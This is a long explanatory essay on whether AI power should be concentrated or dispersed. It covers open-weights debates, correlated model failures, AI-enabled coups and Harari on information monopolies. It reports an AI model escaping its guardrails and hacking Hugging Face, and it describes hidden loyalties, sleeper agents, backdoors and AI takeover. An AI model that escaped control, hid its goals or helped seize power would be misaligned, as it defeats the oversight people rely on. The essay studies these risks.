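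He was right that followers could stay close to the frontier, but reaching it has become far more expensive than he assumed, as OpenAI's $50 billion computing budget suggests. His claim that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it, also looks weaker now that models act as agents. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* discusses an incident in the summer of 2026 in which an OpenAI model escaped its guardrails and hacked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. A developer whose own model does this can be held liable, but only after the damage has occurred.

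### Defences that do not depend on a gatekeeper

Howard expects the well-meaning majority to protect itself if it has the same tools as everyone else. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks this works only if defence is easier than attack. In 2023 he proposed "d/acc", short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers and that do not give more power to a central authority. Examples include air filters, cheap virus tests, vaccine recipes that any modern hospital could follow and more secure software.

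Buterin's 2025 update, *d/acc*, explains the idea by removing one part at a time:

- Without the emphasis on defence, many people hold powerful tools in a world that favours attackers. The result is either a catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who takes permanent control.
- Without decentralisation, everyone depends on an authority that may itself be wrong. Buterin writes that "the center is often itself the source of risk". His example is Covid, where research funded by major governments may have started the pandemic and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.
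- Without acceleration, people lose the benefits of new technology, and whoever secretly breaks the agreement to slow down gets ahead.

Critics concerned with AI safety told Buterin that building defences would take decades, but superintelligence might arrive within a few years. He found this the most compelling objection to his 2023 essay and responded with two stopgaps. The first is liability, which would extend to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks and so give them a reason to secure it. The second, which he would want if liability was not enough, is the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would need new signatures from three international bodies each week to keep running, and each signature would apply to every chip or none.

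This is strong gatekeeping, since any one of the three bodies could halt every large AI system in the world. But none of them could stop a rival's chips without also stopping its own side's. Buterin accepts that neither stopgap would last, because in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what needs a supercomputer today.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar case without assuming that superintelligence is near. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) contrasts non-proliferation with resilience. Non-proliferation limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, through measures such as export controls, licences and bans on open weights. Resilience is society's capacity to deal with harm, through measures such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better defences at the point of attack.

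Advocates of decentralisation mainly object that non-proliferation is brittle. If a society relies on keeping a capability secret, it has little protection once someone leaks the weights, a safety method fails or an adversary trains its own model. Relying on a few models also means that one flaw can affect every product built on them, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if only a few companies can build the best models, only their researchers have the deep access that some safety research requires.

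Narayanan and Kapoor think most resilience measures would help however AI develops, but they concede that promoting competition through open releases could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend such releases cautiously, with a readiness to change course. Their advice therefore depends on a forecast of how AI will develop, even though they reject numerical estimates of catastrophic risk as having no sound basis.

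In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, which tested the argument that many independent developers are safer. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) accepts that restrictions might help in the short run, but points out that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons. If secrecy delays attackers by only a few months, hospitals, schools and power grids need to use those months to improve their defences. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that trying to keep advanced models from bad actors may draw money and attention away from that work. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have so far done little to build resilience, which weakens the case for relying on it soon.

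### The open-weights letter of July 2026

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter organised by Microsoft, brought these arguments to a much larger audience on 24 July 2026. Twenty-five companies and groups signed at first, including Nvidia, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026), and the list later grew to about 270, including OpenAI and Google.

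The letter makes four main claims:

- **Scrutiny:** outside researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.
- **Competition:** many organisations can adapt and sell the same model, which lowers prices and spreads the gains.
- **Control:** customers can keep their data, choose where a model runs and avoid dependence on one supplier.
- **Robustness:** relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure".

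The signatories admit that developers cannot control published weights or easily trace modified versions. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that open models help meet that need. In reply, Amodei disputed that open weights necessarily favour defenders or make safeguards easier to develop.

Many of the signatories would profit from free models. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, while Microsoft, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave rent out computers. Fireworks and Together AI sell access to open models on their own servers. A customer who pays less for the model has more to spend on the chips and servers needed to run it. Mowshowitz makes this point and quotes critics who joked that they looked forward to Nvidia and Microsoft publishing the code of their own software. It is harder to explain why OpenAI and Google signed, because they sell closed models, but signing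 did not commit them to anything.

Commercial interest explains why so many companies signed, but it doesn't show whether they are right. The claim about single points of failure is partly right. When a closed service breaks down or its owner withdraws a model, every customer loses it at once, while a downloaded copy keeps running. But every copy of a model has the same flaws, so protecting against those flaws requires different models, and therefore many independent developers.

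### How many systems have to fail?

The value of independent developers depends on how many must fail before serious harm occurs. Suppose there are five AI systems, each with a 10% chance of failing, and that harm occurs only if a majority fail. There are ten ways to choose three systems out of five, five ways to choose four and one way to choose all five. If the failures are independent, the risk is

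10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.9%

If a single system carries a 10% risk of failure, having five reduces that risk more than tenfold. Five systems could therefore be safer than one even if their developers were somewhat careless, since each could have a failure rate of nearly 25% before the group became as dangerous as the single system.

Now suppose that half the time all five share one cause of failure, such as the same faulty safety method, and so either all work or all fail. The risk is then

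0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.9% ≈ 5.4%

Adding more developers hardly reduces the combined risk further. With nine systems, the risk of a majority failing independently falls to about 0.09%, but the combined risk stays just above 5% because the shared cause remains.

The table shows how the risk from five systems changes with the number of failures needed.

| Failures needed for harm | Risk if failures are independent | Risk if all five share a cause half the time |
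|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 25% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

The first row illustrates the case for concentration, and the third illustrates the case for dispersal. If two failures are enough to cause harm, and the developers' failures share a cause half the time, five systems are barely safer than one.

Which row applies depends mainly on whether the systems that still work can contain the one that fails. If one of five models recommends a fatal dose of a drug, a doctor who consults the others can catch the mistake before the patient takes it. But if one model helps someone release a contagious virus, the other four cannot undo the release, though they may help develop a treatment. Harm that spreads slowly and can be reversed belongs near the bottom of the table, while fast, irreversible harm belongs at the top, as would a superintelligence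 that nobody else could stop.

For several models to make AI safer, someone has to compare them. A hospital that uses only one model can't use the others to catch that model's mistakes. The founders of OpenAI assumed that independent systems would restrain a bad one, which requires people or institutions that can notice the problem and act in time.

### Do different models fail together?

The best evidence on shared failures comes from ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard of 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company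 or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, so the best models may provide the least independent check on one another.

They also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If employers ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each employer picked one of the language models at random to do the ranking, about 20% got none. Some of the agreement between models is legitimate, because a weak applicant should do badly with every careful employer. But an applicant whom the models misjudge in the same way has no other employer to turn to.

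Software engineers have long tried to improve reliability by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. In a classic experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written by different human teams often failed on the same inputs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, repeated the test with twelve AI models and 224 programming problems. If one program fails 10 of 100 tests and another fails 20, chance alone would give them two failures in common on average. The actual overlaps were much larger. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, only 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. When the same model wrote the programs, that share fell below 30%.

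We can apply these results to the calculation for five developers. If the developers share a cause of failure a fraction s of the time, they lose the same fraction of the benefit of independence. An effectiveness of 44% means s is 0.56, which gives a risk of about 6% if harm needs three failures. An effectiveness of 30% gives a risk of about 7%. Programming mistakes may be a poor guide to catastrophes, but assuming that developers share a cause half the time is not especially pessimistic.

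*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written programs cut average failures from about 387 to 131. However, it warns that buying models from different companies is weak evidence of independence. The companies train on much of the same public text, use the same tests, and sometimes distil or fine-tune from the same base models. Open weights make it easier to share a base model, so a startup that adapts a downloaded one may not add an independent source of judgement, even though it adds a competitor.

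Even models with nothing in common can fail together if they rely on the same information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) gives the example of several AI agents that search the same corrupted index or use the same faulty tool, so that a vote among them only repeats the error. Independence therefore also requires separate sources of evidence.

Models' errors can be highly correlated even if the models don share a flaw. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, measured as the forecast probability minus the outcome (0 or 1). Two good forecasters would also have highly correlated errors on this measure, because the same events would surprise both of them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that the amount of excess agreement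 depends on assumptions about the difficulty of the questions and on which models are compared. The programming study is more persuasive because it measures how much a vote improved the result.

### Do people inspect the weights?

The letter's claim about scrutiny relies on the success of open-source software, which anyone can read, correct and redistribute. A programmer can read a line of code and see that it fails to check a password, but no one can read a model's billions of weights and see that it will give dangerous advice. Mowshowitz argues that the benefit of many people looking for flaws applies mostly to software, not to weights.

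Access to weights still allows research that a filtered service does not. Researchers can observe a model's internal activity, retrain it to see whether its safeguards survive, and test it without asking its developer. In a modest example, Kim and colleagues could measure the effect of a shared design only on the leaderboard of open models, because developers of closed models often do not disclose such details.

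It is hard to tell from a model's weights alone how it came to behave as it does, especially when the developer withholds the training data. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) notes that some developers advertise models as open while keeping back what outsiders would need to scrutinise them. Fully open projects, such as those of the Allen Institute for AI, tend to get less attention and use than large corporate models, so people may widely use a model without being able to trace its faults to their source.

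A developer can also let outsiders study a model without publishing its weights, by giving selected researchers access to the model's internals on its own computers, an option that Mowshowitz mentions. This carries less risk of the weights spreading than public release does. But the developer then chooses who examines its model, and it may turn away a researcher who expects to publish an embarrassing result, whereas anyone who can download the weights can study them without permission.

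The comparison with open-source software also fails because volunteers cannot improve frontier AI as easily. A volunteer with a laptop can fix a bug in a program, and the maintainers can include the fix in the next version. Volunteers can adapt an existing model cheaply, but training a new frontier model takes computing power that few organisations can afford. Even in software, important projects often struggle for money, so Buterin argues that decentralised technology needs new forms of public funding.

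The comparison with open-source software works best for customer control, since customers keep the weights they download. That control may not lead to many independent developers. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, recalls in *All Watched Over* (2026) that the computer enthusiasts of the 1970s wanted small, cheap machines to replace the mainframes of large companies, and got them with personal computers. AI has been moving the other way, towards larger models in larger data centres. Barak thinks "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence", but that concentration could be the default unless people deliberately build and deploy AI to prevent it.

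## How control of AI could become lasting political power

Some researchers fear a catastrophe even if a company or government with a monopoly on the best AI never loses control of it and never lets a terrorist use it, because the people giving the orders could use obedient AI to take power and keep it. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) class a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk, alongside human extinction, because humanity could not recover from it and learn from the mistake.

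### Why rulers need other people

A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to hold the streets, officials to stop the count and workers to keep the power stations running. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn somebody. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this dependence spreads power through society, even under dictators. Mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too.

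Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing and reporting it. The plot gets past all of them with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. A plot that needs 100 officers has almost no chance. If the officers are replaced with copies of a single AI system that has a 10% chance of refusing, the copies all respond to the order in the same way, so the plot succeeds 90% of the time, however many copies it needs. Real officers don't decide independently either, since many will join whichever side they expect to win, but they vary more than copies of one program.

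Human refusal also matters in war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) credits human control with helping to prevent nuclear war and asks whether military AI could allow the same kind of disobedience. It suggests that each country might benefit from insisting that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons.

A plotter could do without human helpers only if AI could outperform top experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and could run robots in place of soldiers. In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues considered this far beyond existing systems but plausible within five to ten years. They also estimated that an AI as efficient as the human brain could run as one million to ten billion copies in 2030, if the largest AI company can then perform 10²³ operations a second and a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹³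 to 10¹⁷. Even a million copies would far outnumber the staff of any AI company, and they would not tire. On the same assumptions about the brain and AI efficiency, the chips that OpenAI was using in December 2025 would support between about 14,000 and 140 million copies.

### AI that answers to one leader

The simplest route to an AI-enabled coup is for a leader to have AI systems that openly put his or her orders above the law. Heads of state and senior commanders are best placed to attempt this because they already have formal authority to give orders. It can work only if the army or government has put AI into jobs where people could once refuse orders, and has given too much weight to one person's commands.

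Control of AI could become lasting political power without anybody planning a coup. An AI that follows only lawful orders has to decide what is lawful, even in a constitutional crisis where the courts and the president disagree. Generals may not want a weapon that makes such judgements, and an army that fears losing a war may deploy systems before anyone has settled the question. Someone who did plan a coup would not need the whole army. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

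A leader could also weaken a democracy gradually. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. With cheap AI officials, a president could investigate every opponent for minor offences, or replace electoral commission staff who might object to a fraudulent count. After taking power, the new ruler could replace even close allies, and strikes would achieve little if AI did the strikers' work.

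The main defences are to train AI to refuse illegal orders and to divide military command so that no single person controls enough force for a coup. A determined leader might remove both defences. But if doing so requires the consent of other powerful people, the attempt warns them and gives them a chance to resist.

### Hidden loyalties

An AI system could also appear to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think a senior executive at a leading AI developer is the most likely to arrange this, though an official, an employee or a foreign spy might also try.

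Once AI systems do most of a company's research, its chief executive could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors and help them get through safety tests. Eventually the army would buy one of these systems, or use one to design its weapons, without knowing whom it obeyed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a faster version, a "snap coup", in which an engineer or a hacker inserts a hidden means of control into a superintelligent system.

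Building AI with a secret loyalty would require development with little human oversight, and the loyalty would have to escape auditors. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they have a chance to act on them. But in 2025 Davidson and colleagues judged this kind of deception basic, easy to discover and very hard to put into a prominent model unnoticed. They accept that detection methods may improve as well as deception. Auditors would have a better chance of finding a hidden loyalty if they had access to the model's internals, its training data and the code that produced it. Companies would also need security controls that apply even to their own executives.

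Davidson and colleagues also recommend that armies use AI from several independent developers. The benefit depends on how much force a coup requires. An army with five suppliers is more likely to buy at least one disloyal system than an army with one, but each supplier's AI would control only a fifth of the force. Using several suppliers therefore lowers the risk of a successful coup if the other four-fifths can resist, but raises it if a fifth is enough to seize the capital.

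### Exclusive access to superior AI

A small group could attempt a coup even if the army used no AI, provided the group's own AI was far better than anyone else's. The group could use its AI to design weapons and build them in automated factories, with no human workers to raise the alarm. If the army used robots, the group could hack them. A head of state might seize power without force, using AI to find legal loopholes, target propaganda and win elections by large margins.

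To do this, the group needs a wide lead and a way to keep others from sharing it. Davidson and colleagues expected the number of leading developers to fall as costs rose, and the number of people with full access inside each one to fall as AI replaced researchers. The evidence on the number of developers is mixed. Costs have risen steeply, but the market for running models has become less concentrated since 2023, and open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones. However, if AI greatly speeds up AI research, even a lead of a few months could be decisive.

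Gatekeeping itself creates exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues predicted that developers would withhold their most powerful hacking systems for safety reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos in 2026. Withholding a system makes it harder for criminals to misuse, but may not constrain the company's chief executive, or a president who demands access on national security grounds.

They propose sharing general reasoning and strategic abilities with the public if this is safe, and otherwise with many people inside the company, its auditors, and the executive and legislative branches of government. Weapons development would require close government oversight. They would avoid a single national AI project unless it was necessary to reduce other risks.

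A developer or country with a temporary lead might also make it permanent by legal means. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that whoever is ahead could file patents on an unprecedented scale or shape regulations in their favour.

### Does roughly equal power keep people cooperative?

People with good intentions may not keep them once they hold a monopoly of power. People behave well partly because they depend on others who are about as powerful as they are. A trader who cheats loses customers, and a politician who lies may lose votes. Someone whom nobody can punish or abandon feels much less of this pressure. Some critics of a single dominant AI project compare it to the One Ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts even those who hope to do good with it. Such a project would also attract people who want power for its own sake.

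On this view, a monopoly on advanced AI is wrong even if its owner is kind, because everyone else is at the owner's mercy. Several projects would be safer than one because they could restrain each other, though they might also collude. Letting many companies adapt and sell a single project's model would help less, since the project could cut off their access.

The analogy has limits. Equal power did not stop the great powers of Europe from fighting two world wars. The threat of losing friends or customers also would not deter the few people willing to destroy civilisation at any cost to themselves, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual". The argument supports having several powerful institutions that can hold one another to account, but not giving everyone the most dangerous capabilities.

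### The intelligence curse

Ordinary people could lose their influence without a coup. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies invest in people because people bring in money and because they can threaten the powerful by voting, striking or rebelling. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. If AI does the work, educating people no longer raises tax revenue, and the government can tax AI companies instead.

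Drago and Laine compare the effect of AI to the "resource curse" of countries that live on oil or minerals. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth more than $24 trillion, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect because it does not run out and could replace officials and soldiers as well as workers. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If governments began to rely on AI companies for revenue the way Saudi Arabia relies on oil, that would be a warning sign.

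Resource wealth does not always have this result, and *The Intelligence Curse* discusses two exceptions. Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and its public fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. Oman is an autocracy with about as much resource income per person as Equatorial Guinea, but its child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality was still 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which can push a ruler to win public support by providing welfare.

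Drago and Laine doubt that revolt would work against a ruler with AI surveillance and armed drones. Norway is the stronger counterexample, because it shows that a democracy can gain a huge new source of income and still serve its citizens. But Norway built its institutions before that income arrived, and few countries have institutions as good.

More developers would not necessarily prevent the intelligence curse, because competing companies would each still have a reason to replace expensive workers with cheaper AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the computer scientist David Duvenaud argues that even if AI faithfully serves particular people or groups, civilisation as a whole could still move towards outcomes nobody wants.

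People also disagree about who would end up with the power. *The Intelligence Curse*, the series this argument comes from, warns that today's power structures could become permanent. But Duvenaud, quoted by Wilbin, draws a comparison with England's aristocrats, who owned the land and had all the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Today's leaders might lose their position in the same way, though that would not return power to the public.

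### How experts rank the risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The researchers ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

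Each expert rated the severity of risks within their expertise by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage of another kind, such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts gave these ratings twice, first assuming that the world takes no further precautions and then assuming that it takes practical, cost-effective ones.

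They ranked "power centralization" fourth, with an average severity of 3.47 out of 5. The three risks above it all scored 3.49, so the order means little. Of all the experts, 23.5% named it among their three greatest concerns, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for five of the risks.

| Risk | No further precautions | Practical precautions |
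|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) | 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

The experts expected precautions to reduce the risk from centralised power less than the other four risks. One reason they gave was that AI developers are often best placed to capture the benefits, which further strengthens their position.

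The 18% estimate (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%) covers more than dictatorship. The category includes unfair distribution of AI's benefits and greater inequality, and an economic loss of $100 billion counts as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. The study is better evidence that specialists take centralised power about as seriously as misalignment than it is of the probability of either.

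### Fear of AI as a reason to concentrate it

Sam Altman has argued that fear of losing control of AI could put it in too few hands. In an August interview with the podcaster David Senra, he said he worried about AI escaping human control, but also about people so frightened of this that they conclude "We should trade off a lot of liberty for safety" (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). Wheatley takes this as a reference to Amodei, though Altman does not name him in the quoted remarks.

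*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes how the emergency powers that states take on during pandemics, security threats and economic shocks can become permanent if nothing forces states to give them up. It recommends laws under which emergency AI systems shut down automatically on a set date. Bostrom's proposal for near-total surveillance is an extreme example of what Altman fears.

Altman has an interest in weaker government control because it would leave more decisions to OpenAI. But a danger may be real even if some people use it to justify taking power.

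### What could keep power dispersed?

Concentrated control of AI is not in itself a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's future and any realistic way to regain it. Handing decisions to AI does not meet that definition while people can still overrule the system, replace it or change the rules. A company with 80% of the chatbot market is powerful, but a court can still fine it and a government can break it up.

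Rival states are another obstacle. Davidson and colleagues accept that if plotters captured only one state, other states could prevent them from ruling it forever. The exceptions would be if the captured state were far enough ahead to dominate the world, or if permanent treaties forbade outside interference. In 2026, American and Chinese developers were close enough in capability to make sudden world domination look unlikely, unless one of them had a much better undisclosed system.

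Armies and courts can also adapt. A general who knows about the risk of AI-enabled coups can demand a divided chain of command before buying autonomous tanks. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that AI could even strengthen institutions by improving records and reducing corruption, if it helps human overseers instead of replacing them. But there is already evidence of the opposite effect. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems across political regimes and found that centralised data, heavy reliance on automation and weak oversight can support authoritarian practices in any of them. The systems do not have to be advanced, or even very accurate, to do this.

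Wide access to AI could also help people plotting a coup. A colonel with a downloaded model could remove its safeguards and plan a coup on a private computer, where no developer would see the requests. The developer of a closed model could look for suspicious patterns across many sessions, though many of the requests would resemble ordinary lobbying or military planning. Wide access makes a coup easier to attempt, but it also gives the colonel's opponents similar tools, which makes it harder for the coup to succeed.

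No one knows how likely such an attempt is. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would seize power if they could. They think many would try only if it were easy, so even imperfect safeguards could prevent a good share of attempts.

### Would rule by AI be worse?

If concentrating control of AI makes it less likely that AI will escape human control but more likely that a person will use it to seize power, the case for concentration depends partly on which outcome would be worse. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, leans towards the view that human takeover would be worse, because developers train AI systems to be helpful and honest and can monitor them closely, whereas evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty. Human rulers may also be vengeful or sadistic.

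The comparison has to be between the people and AI systems that would seize power, not the average ones. Suppose we score the values of each, with higher scores for better values, and both sets of scores are normally distributed. Human scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. AI scores average 1 but with a standard deviation of 2, because nobody knows much about the values of future systems. If only those scoring below −1 would seize power, the humans who did so would average −1.53 and the AI systems −2.05, so the AI rulers would be worse even though AI is better on average.

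The note uses a graph to make this argument, then qualifies it. Seizing power may depend more on a willingness to break rules than on bad goals. If an AI took over, its developers would have failed to make it obedient, but some of the good values they tried to give it might have survived. People who seize power, by contrast, are likely to be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless. The note also concedes that future AI may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward results, which would do less to make it kind.

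Critics on the forum LessWrong, replying to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, argue that an AI takeover is much more likely to end in extinction. They say that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, and that most human desires, even the desire to be feared, involve other people. Extinction is also permanent, whereas survivors of a dictatorship might one day live under a better government. A defender of the view that human takeover might be worse answers that past tyrants needed other people's cooperation, while a ruler with advanced AI could kill most of humanity and replace them with more agreeable machines.

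People rank the dangers of an AI-backed dictatorship and an AI takeover differently because they disagree about how likely each is to end in extinction, whether the dictatorship could ever fall, and how much of its training a rebellious AI would retain. The easier someone thinks alignment is, the more reason they have to fear the person giving the AI orders rather than the AI itself.

A human coup carried out with AI could also lead to a takeover by the AI itself. A commenter in the forum discussion *AI-enabled coups* points out that a person who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and cannot easily use other people to control it. Davidson and colleagues warn that an AI with hidden goals of its own might help with a coup and then overthrow the new ruler.

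## Harari's warning about information monopolies

A company or government could also gain lasting power by controlling what people know. If most people learned about the world through its AI systems, and used the same systems to check what they had learned, it could hide its own mistakes without using force. The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari has warned for years about information collecting in one place, most fully in *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks from the Stone Age to AI. But he doesn't conclude that information should simply flow freely, because he thinks that has often gone badly too.

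### Why more information does not mean more truth

In the interview *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari says he expects fiction to beat truth in an open contest. Many people assume that lies lose out in the end if everyone can publish, which he calls the naive view of information. A scholar who wants to write truthfully about the Roman Empire may spend ten years learning Latin, Greek and how to read inscriptions, and must then work out whether a given inscription was propaganda. Someone making up a story can write the first thing that comes to mind. Truth is also complicated and often painful, while fiction can be as simple and flattering as its author likes.

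Fiction survives partly because it is useful. In *Nexus*, as quoted by Kirkus Reviews, Harari writes that "most information is not an attempt to represent reality". Much of it connects people. Nobody knows what Jesus looked like, yet billions of similar portraits have helped unite strangers for almost 2,000 years, both to build hospitals and to fight crusades.

A society needs some truth and some order, and the two can conflict. Harari gives the example of a country building an atomic bomb. If the physicists get their facts wrong, the bomb won't explode. But the project also needs millions of other people, including miners, engineers and farmers, and an ideology can motivate them whether or not it is true. He thinks that people who know how to keep order usually give orders to those who merely know the facts, as Communist ideologues did to Soviet physicists.

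Ezra Klein (2026), in *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion*, asked Harari whether a society could have too much truth. Harari agreed that an absolute commitment to truth makes a very difficult political programme, but he distinguished fiction from lying. The US Constitution begins with "We the people", which openly presents its principles as a human invention, and it includes a procedure for amendment. The Ten Commandments, like the original Constitution, tolerate slavery, but they are presented as the word of God and include no way to change them.

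The amendment procedure is one example of what Harari calls a self-correcting mechanism, an institution that finds and repairs a system's errors. Other examples are elections, independent courts, a free press and scientific peer review. Elections alone are not enough, because a government that controls the courts and the newspapers can hold an election every four years and win 90% of the vote each time.

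### One centre or many

Harari sees democracy and dictatorship as two ways of moving information, as well as two sets of values. In a dictatorship, information flows to one centre, which makes the decisions and sends orders. In a democracy, some information goes to the capital, but companies, associations and individuals exchange much of it among themselves and make most decisions without asking permission.

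Harari uses this difference to explain the Soviet collapse. Officials at the centre could not process a whole country's information fast enough, so they made bad economic decisions, and nobody had the power to correct them. In the United States, many people made decisions separately, and voters could replace a politician who made a bad decision.

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related argument against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). If a source of tin runs out, the price rises and manufacturers around the world use less of it, though few know why. A planner would have to find out how much tin every factory could do without. Much of that depends on what people on the spot know, such as which machine is idle and which customer can wait, and this information would be out of date before it reached the planner.

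Harari is mainly concerned with how much information the centre can process, while Hayek is mainly concerned with how much can reach it. Faster computers solve the first problem but not necessarily the second. Phones, sensors and payment records capture much that no planner could have seen in 1945, so AI weakens Hayek's argument too. But a factory manager who fears punishment may send false figures to an AI as readily as to an official. And some facts don't exist until somebody has to choose, such as how much a customer would pay for tin in a shortage.

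### What AI could change

In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), Harari warned that AI might turn centralised information from a handicap for dictators into an advantage. Too much information overwhelms people, but machine learning generally improves with more of it. He argued that a government that ignored privacy and put everything about a billion people into one database would get better algorithms than a country with partial records on a million. If it also made every citizen hand over DNA and medical records, it would gain an immense lead in medical research.

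Harari's argument is strongest for data that a government can keep to itself, such as medical records. It is weaker for general language models, because rival developers can collect much of the same public text and train on one another's outputs. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so no private store of data has yet given its owner a lasting lead.

Harari's 2018 essay includes another argument for centralisation, based on the speed of updates rather than the amount of data. When the World Health Organization identifies a new disease, it can't instantly inform every human doctor, but a company could update billions of AI doctors in a split second. That would let it correct a mistake everywhere at once, though a faulty update would spread just as quickly.

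By the time he wrote *Nexus*, Harari was calling the idea that AI favours dictatorships a prominent hypothesis that not everyone accepts. His main reason for doubt is that AI makes mistakes too. In October 2017 a Palestinian labourer posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer on Facebook, with the Arabic for "Good morning!" The site's software mistranslated this as "Hurt them", and Israeli security forces arrested him. They released him when they realised the software was wrong. Under what Harari calls "Leninist AI", a central system that nobody can overrule, no one could correct such an error.

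A simple calculation shows how much correction matters. Let a be the chance each year that a sound system adopts a disastrous policy, and c the chance each year that someone then corrects it. In the long run, the share of time the system spends in error is

a / (a + c)

A democracy with a 10% chance of falling into error each year and a 50% chance of correcting it is in error 0.1/0.6, or 17%, of the time in the long run. A central AI with a 2% chance of error each year is five times as reliable, but if nobody can correct it, the probability that it is in error after t years is 1 − 0.98ᵗ, which reaches 17% after nine years and 45% after thirty. These invented numbers illustrate how a more accurate system can become the more dangerous one within a decade if nobody can correct it.

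Dictators have their own reason to be wary of AI. Harari points out that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, while powerful subordinates assassinated, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. When one person holds all the power, a subordinate can control the state by controlling that person. A ruler who relies on AI for information gives it the same opportunity, and if he has silenced the press, he has little to check its reports against. To steer a democracy, an AI would also have to mislead the legislature, the courts and the newspapers.

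### Why free flow is not enough

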